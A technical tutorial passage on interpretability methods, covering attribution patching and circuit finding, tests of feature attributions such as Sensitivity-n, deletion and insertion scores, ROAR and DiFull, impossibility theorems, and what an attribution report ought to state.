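GIM is designed to find good circuits rather than to estimate the effects of single components. When one token loses attention, softmax shifts the weight to others, and if these carry the same information, the output hardly changes. The effect of patching each of these tokens alone is then close to zero, as for x1 in the example function, but a circuit that leaves them all out fails. A method that gives credit to such substitutes is by design less accurate at estimating the effects of single components.

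Zhang and Wang's tests fit this explanation. GIM worsened the estimates for the five most important heads on 12 of 13 tasks, and it raised the error on the GPT-2 name task from 18% to 55%. But in another comparison, GIM lowered the median error for Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Both results are possible if GIM improves estimates for typical heads but worsens them for the heads with the largest effects. The same comparison found a median error of 2.9% for AtP*, but its description of the layer-blocking step differs from the original, so it may not have tested the same method.

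Estimating single effects accurately can also produce good circuits. On the MIB benchmark from the previous section, the five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five of six tests. For Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.027 (lower is better), compared with 0.086 for EAP and 0.070 for EAP-IG. The correction is meant to approximate exact patching, which makes exact patching's poor score on the same benchmark more puzzling.

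### Screening, flagging and rerunning

Kramár et al. and Zhang and Wang both recommend screening all components with gradients and reserving methods that need more compute for a short list. A model often has few enough heads and blocks to patch each one exactly without screening, but it has too many neurons to do this when each neuron is counted separately at every token position. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion such neuron positions.

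Taken together, the results suggest this order of work:

1. Run attribution patching on all components, with the attention fix from AtP* if queries and keys are among them.
2. Patch about 64 components exactly, drawn from the whole range of estimates. If the estimates and the measured effects are nearly unrelated, as for the robot model π0.5, the screening is worthless and the analyst needs a different method or coarser components.
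3. Patch the components with the largest estimates exactly, in descending order, until the measured effects are too small to matter. This removes the false alarms.
4. Flag components that the ranking could have missed. Likely candidates are those in early layers, those whose activation changes a lot although the gradient is near zero, and those whose estimate changes sharply when the backward pass skips a layer. Patch these exactly as well.
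5. Patch random subsets of the remaining components, as Kramár and colleagues do to put a statistical limit on the size of the effects still missing. If these subsets have large effects, go back to step 4 with a longer list.
6. If the sizes of the remaining effects matter, and not only their ranks, add the median error from step 2 to their estimates.

Second derivatives are optional in this procedure. They can help choose candidates in step 4, but once a component is on the list, an exact run measures its effect with less computation.

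## Testing an attribution against the model

An analyst can check an attribution of input features by running the model, just as activation patching checks estimates for components. The sum of the contributions of a group of features is a prediction of how much the output will drop if the analyst sets the whole group to its baseline values. One run of the model with those values gives the actual drop.

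### Predicting the effect of removing a group

This is the idea behind Sensitivity-n, the property from Ancona and colleagues that the first section introduced. As a formula, it requires for every group S of n features that

sum of the contributions in S = F(x) − F(x with the features in S at their baseline values)

The example function has three pairs to test. The predictions come from the contributions found earlier, which were (0, 2, 2) for occlusion, (0, 2, 4) for gradient times difference and (½, 7/6, 4/3) for integrated gradients (IG).

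| Features set to 0 | Real drop | Occlusion | Gradient times difference | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.83 |

Occlusion gets x1 and x3 exactly right because these two features don't interact. Which estimator does best overall depends on the size of the groups, as the average absolute errors show:

| Group size | Occlusion | Gradient times difference | IG |
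|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Both values are zero by construction, since occlusion measures single removals and IG satisfies completeness. If a comparison uses only one of these sizes, the choice of size determines which method scores better.

The contributions (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) would predict the drop for every pair exactly, but they add up to 3.5 and give x3 only a quarter of its single-feature difference. The contributions that predict best therefore depend on the group size, so an analyst should test the sizes that matter for the intended use.

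Ancona and colleagues knew that no method they studied could pass for every n on a nonlinear model, so in 2017 they measured correlation instead. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of features at each size, from one feature to about 80% of them, and correlated the predicted drops with the real ones. Occlusion's correlation fell as the groups grew, but on simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups. They recommended IG and two related methods for capturing the joint effects of many features. On one small digit classifier, gradient times input behaved more like occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did, probably because the slope at the input was close to the average slope for each feature.

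Correlation ignores the scale of the contributions. For single features in the example, IG has a correlation of 0.98 with the real drops in output, despite an average error of 0.67. Reporting the average error alongside the correlation reveals such errors in scale. For pairs, all three estimators have a negative correlation, because removing x1 and x2 together lowers the output most, but no estimator predicts a larger drop for that pair than for the others.

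Random groups can also miss an important interaction. With 20 features, 100 random pairs have only a 41% chance of including any particular pair. Adding groups chosen by hand, such as all the sentences that state the same fact, can therefore help.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Many comparisons of attribution methods use only the ranking of the features. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains the answers of models that read both images and text, describes a typical procedure:

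1. Rank the features by the absolute size of their contributions and divide them into up to 20 groups of about equal size.
2. For deletion, start from the full input and replace one group after another, beginning with the highest-ranked, recording the output each time.
3. For insertion, start with every feature replaced and restore the groups in the same order.

The score is usually the area under the resulting curve. With a good ranking, the output falls quickly during deletion, giving a small area, and rises quickly during insertion, giving a large one. Some papers combine the two by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

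It helps to check whether a higher or lower score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records how often the predicted class changes instead of how far its probability falls, so a large deletion area is good. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes one score as the area under the probability curve when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and says that higher is better, although a good attribution would make the probability fall quickly and leave a small area.

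The example function has few enough features that we can compare all their possible orders. The area under the curve here is the curve's average height, with straight lines joining the points.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x2, x1 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 1.17 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.5 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 1.17 | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.83 |
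| x2, x1, x3 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 1.17 |

IG and gradient times difference both rank the features in the order x3, x2, x1, so they get the same scores even though they assign different contributions. Occlusion gives x2 and x3 the same value, so its insertion score depends on how the software breaks the tie.

No order is best on both tests. The best deletion order removes x1 second, because once x2 is gone, x1 alone keeps the first part of the function at its maximum. The best insertion order restores x1 last, because x2 has already raised that part to its maximum. For the same reason, measuring the exact effect of removing each feature on its own doesn't guarantee the best score. In the example, this method gives x1 a value of 0 and ranks it last, while the best deletion order puts it second. By contrast, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled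 Retained Information* argues that Value Zeroing, which sets features to zero and measures the effect, should in theory be the upper limit on both tests when they measure probability.

Ranking features by the absolute size of their contributions can also worsen the deletion score of a correct attribution, because removing a feature with a large negative contribution early raises the output. Ranking by signed contributions avoids this but tests the negative features only at the end.

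A good deletion score also doesn't show that an attribution found everything relevant. In *DMDIntel* (2026), masking the words that IG ranked highest greatly reduced the accuracy of language models on a dataset of hateful posts. IG had picked out a few explicit words and missed others that mattered in context. Removing the explicit words was enough to change the prediction, so IG scored well even though its explanation was partial. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but the problem can arise with any model whose predictions depend heavily on a few words.

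### Unnatural inputs

Deletion and insertion run the model on altered inputs, so they share two problems described in the section on baselines. The output may drop only because the altered input is unnatural, and the test may favour a method that uses the same replacement values. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 80 comparisons in its main deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. These tests replaced whole sentences of the prompt with the marker that normally ends a text, which made the prompts unnatural.

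Deleting tokens shortens the text, which can also affect the result. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations replace tokens for this reason.

How serious the objection is depends on what the attribution is meant to show. If it is only meant to divide the difference between F(x) and F(x') among the features, the model's outputs on mixtures of x and x' are legitimate evidence, however odd the mixtures look. Those outputs are weaker evidence if the attribution is meant to show that the model relies on a word in ordinary text.

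One reply is to use several kinds of replacement and compare each result with those for random sets of tokens of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did this for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of the tokens and either deleted the rest or filled the gaps with tokens from other texts. They repeated the test with 50 random sets and counted how many the attribution beat. In their example, the attribution for a positive film review picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". These words beat 92% of the random sets under deletion but 68% when "a" and "an" fill the gaps.

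The random sets are a useful control because removing most of a text damages almost any prediction. In a related test on the reasoning steps of larger models, one attribution for Llama-70B had a raw score of 0.86, well above the 0.5 threshold for a good result, but beat only 20% of the random sets.

The choice of replacement sometimes reversed the conclusion. In the most extreme case, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights for Llama-3.2 beat 86% of random sets under deletion but 43% when the gaps were filled. For Qwen, both figures were about 77%. Switching the replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 comparisons of attention weights, and on short texts the median difference between the two methods was 1.7 percentage points.

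Basu and Chakraborty found that attributions, mostly gradient-based ones, did worse than random sets in 18 of 56 English deletion tests. In 16 of these 18 tests, the attribution still beat over 40% of the random sets, so most were nearly uninformative rather than strongly misleading. The tests on language models covered attention weights and gradients, not integrated gradients.

Another reply, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model so that it can handle altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests the fine-tuned model instead of the one in use, and that fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset.

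### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", replaces the highest-ranked features of every example in the training and test data, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on altered inputs, it no longer fails simply because they are unfamiliar. If accuracy falls much further than it does after replacing random features, the highest-ranked features held information that the remaining features don't contain.

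ROAR can't show whether the original model used those features. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, as in the section on baselines, and the original model uses only x1. An attribution that gives all the credit to x1 is correct, but after the analyst removes x1, the new model can learn to use x2 and be just as accurate. ROAR would then score the correct attribution like one that credits an irrelevant feature.

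The positions of the replaced features can also reveal the correct label. If an attribution highlights the strokes of a handwritten digit, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a grey outline of the digit, which the new model can learn to recognize. High accuracy after removal therefore doesn't prove that the removed pixels were unimportant.

Retraining tests need a separate training run for each method and each fraction of removed features, which is impractical for large language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports that these tests ranked its methods in the same order as deletion tests, but it does not give the numbers.

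### Image regions that cannot matter

A test can also use a model in which some features are irrelevant by design. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele built such a test, DiFull, for image classifiers. They arranged four photos in a two-by-two grid but passed each one through the network separately and gave each its own final classification step. The score for the top-left photo therefore couldn't depend on the other three, and any credit given to those three for that score is an error. The test measures the share of positive contributions that falls on the correct photo, which is 1 for a perfect method and ¼ for one that spreads credit evenly.

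The bottom-right photo showed the same class as the top-left one, but only one of them affected the score. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their average gradients, wrongly highlighted both. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results, also gave credit to irrelevant photos, because it credits all the pixels that are visible together.

Gradient times input and IG scored almost perfectly on DiFull, and occlusion did well too. This was predictable, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero and covering that pixel doesn't change the output. DiFull can rule out methods that credit irrelevant features, but it can't show which of the three estimators is best. It also doesn't measure how a method divides credit within the relevant photo, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

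In an older version of the test, all four photos pass through the network together. IG did poorly there when applied to the pixels, and blurring its maps improved the score considerably. On DiFull, the same blurring slightly lowered the score because it moved credit across the borders between photos. Blurring can therefore improve localization of the object while crediting pixels that have no effect. The older test is also harder to interpret, because the model may actually use two of the photos if they show similar dogs.

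### What contributions cannot reveal

Even an attribution without any numerical error can't answer every question about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees only the contributions and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed slightly. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether raising or lowering a value would help. Their main theorem has three conditions:

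- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function. IG and the Shapley values computed by SHAP satisfy both requirements.
- **The baseline is not confined to the range of changes in question.** With a single baseline, the feature's baseline value must lie outside that range.
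- **The set of possible models is rich enough.** It must include functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule based on the contributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule correctly identifies each rising function with probability at least p, it correctly identifies some falling functions with probability at most 1 − p.

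We can see why with just one feature. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and consider four functions that start at 0 and change slope at ½.

| Function | Slope below ½ | Slope above ½ | Contribution | Change in output if x rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the contribution at f(1) − f(0). A, B and C therefore get the same contribution, although near the input their outputs rise, fall and stay flat, respectively. A and D behave identically near the input but get different contributions. More integration steps can't help, because all these values are already exact. The same problem occurs with more features when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.

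Occlusion isn't complete in general, but it gives the same contributions for these four functions, so it can't distinguish A, B and C either.

Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. This is misleading because IG meets both requirements the theorem places on a method. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the contributions, but it doesn't make them a wrong way to divide the difference from the baseline.

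Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew such an inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to criteria that are only on or off, because it requires a feature with more than a few values. But the conclusion is still unsafe, since a Shapley value can be zero when a feature raises the output in some combinations with other features and lowers it in others.

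The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the contributions predicted the direction or size of the change in the network's output. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On the tabular data, gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better, as one would expect when the changes are small. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but those tests changed single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own.

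The theorem does not apply in some cases. For a linear model, the contribution divided by the feature's distance from its baseline is the slope everywhere. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, the user can run the model with the feature at several values. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By the paper's formula, five random runs have a 92% chance of detecting it. For ten features that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% requires about 20,000 runs, so direct testing works best for a few features.

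### Tests on generated text

A test can also measure the wrong thing when a language model generates text. The model uses the tokens it has already written as input for the next one, so they can receive credit along with the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". IG assigns much of the credit for "noir" to the French words before it if all tokens can receive credit, but assigns the most to "black" if only the prompt can. Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word "noir" came from.

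On 120 questions from a public dataset, the tokens that the model OLMoE had already generated received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. Someone who wanted to know how the prompt led to the answer could wrongly conclude that the question mattered less than those tokens.

Nguyen recommends that a removal test change only the features that can receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same output as the attribution. When the output is a whole answer, this means computing the probability of the original answer after each change rather than generating a new one.

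A model's design can also undermine the completeness check, as in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. If the software chooses the subnetworks again at each point on the path, IG leaves a large completeness gap. Keeping the original choice fixed reduces the gap substantially, probably because the output jumps when the choice changes and the proof of completeness requires a continuous function. But a model with fixed choices is a different function from the one that produced the answer, so a report should state which function the attribution explains. Nguyen also found that completeness and removal tests can disagree, so it is worth reporting both.

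### What to report

Readers can't repeat or judge an analysis from the attribution map alone. Sarpong and Commey argue that authors should state the assumptions behind an attribution along with its result. For IG, the following table covers the choices discussed so far, and its last column shows a report for the example function.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Logit, probability or logit difference, and for which class or answer | F, with a value of 3 at the input |
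| Feature unit | Pixels, patches, words or sentences, how their contributions were combined, and what stayed fixed | x1, x2 and x3 separately |
| Baseline | Its values, the model's output there, and the result with a second baseline | (0, 0, 0), output 0; with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), x1 falls to 0 |
| Path | Straight line or another route | Straight line |
| Rule and steps | Integration rule, number of steps, and the largest change after the last doubling | Right endpoints, 80 steps, change of 0.03 |
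| Completeness gap | As a share of the total difference | 0.4% |
| Contributions | With their signs | 0.49, 1.17, 1.36 |
| Direct checks | Real drops for the top features, alone and together | x2: 2; x3: 2; both: 2 |

For occlusion, the report should give the patch size and stride instead of the path, integration rule and number of steps, which don't apply. For gradient times difference, it should give the point where the software took the gradient.

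The direct checks add information that the contributions lack. In the example, they show that x2 and x3 work together.

Removing each of the top five features alone, every pair of them, and all five together takes 16 extra runs. Removing, say, 50 random groups of five as well shows whether the top five matter more than other features. If someone plans to act on the result by changing a particular feature, the report should also include a run with that exact change.
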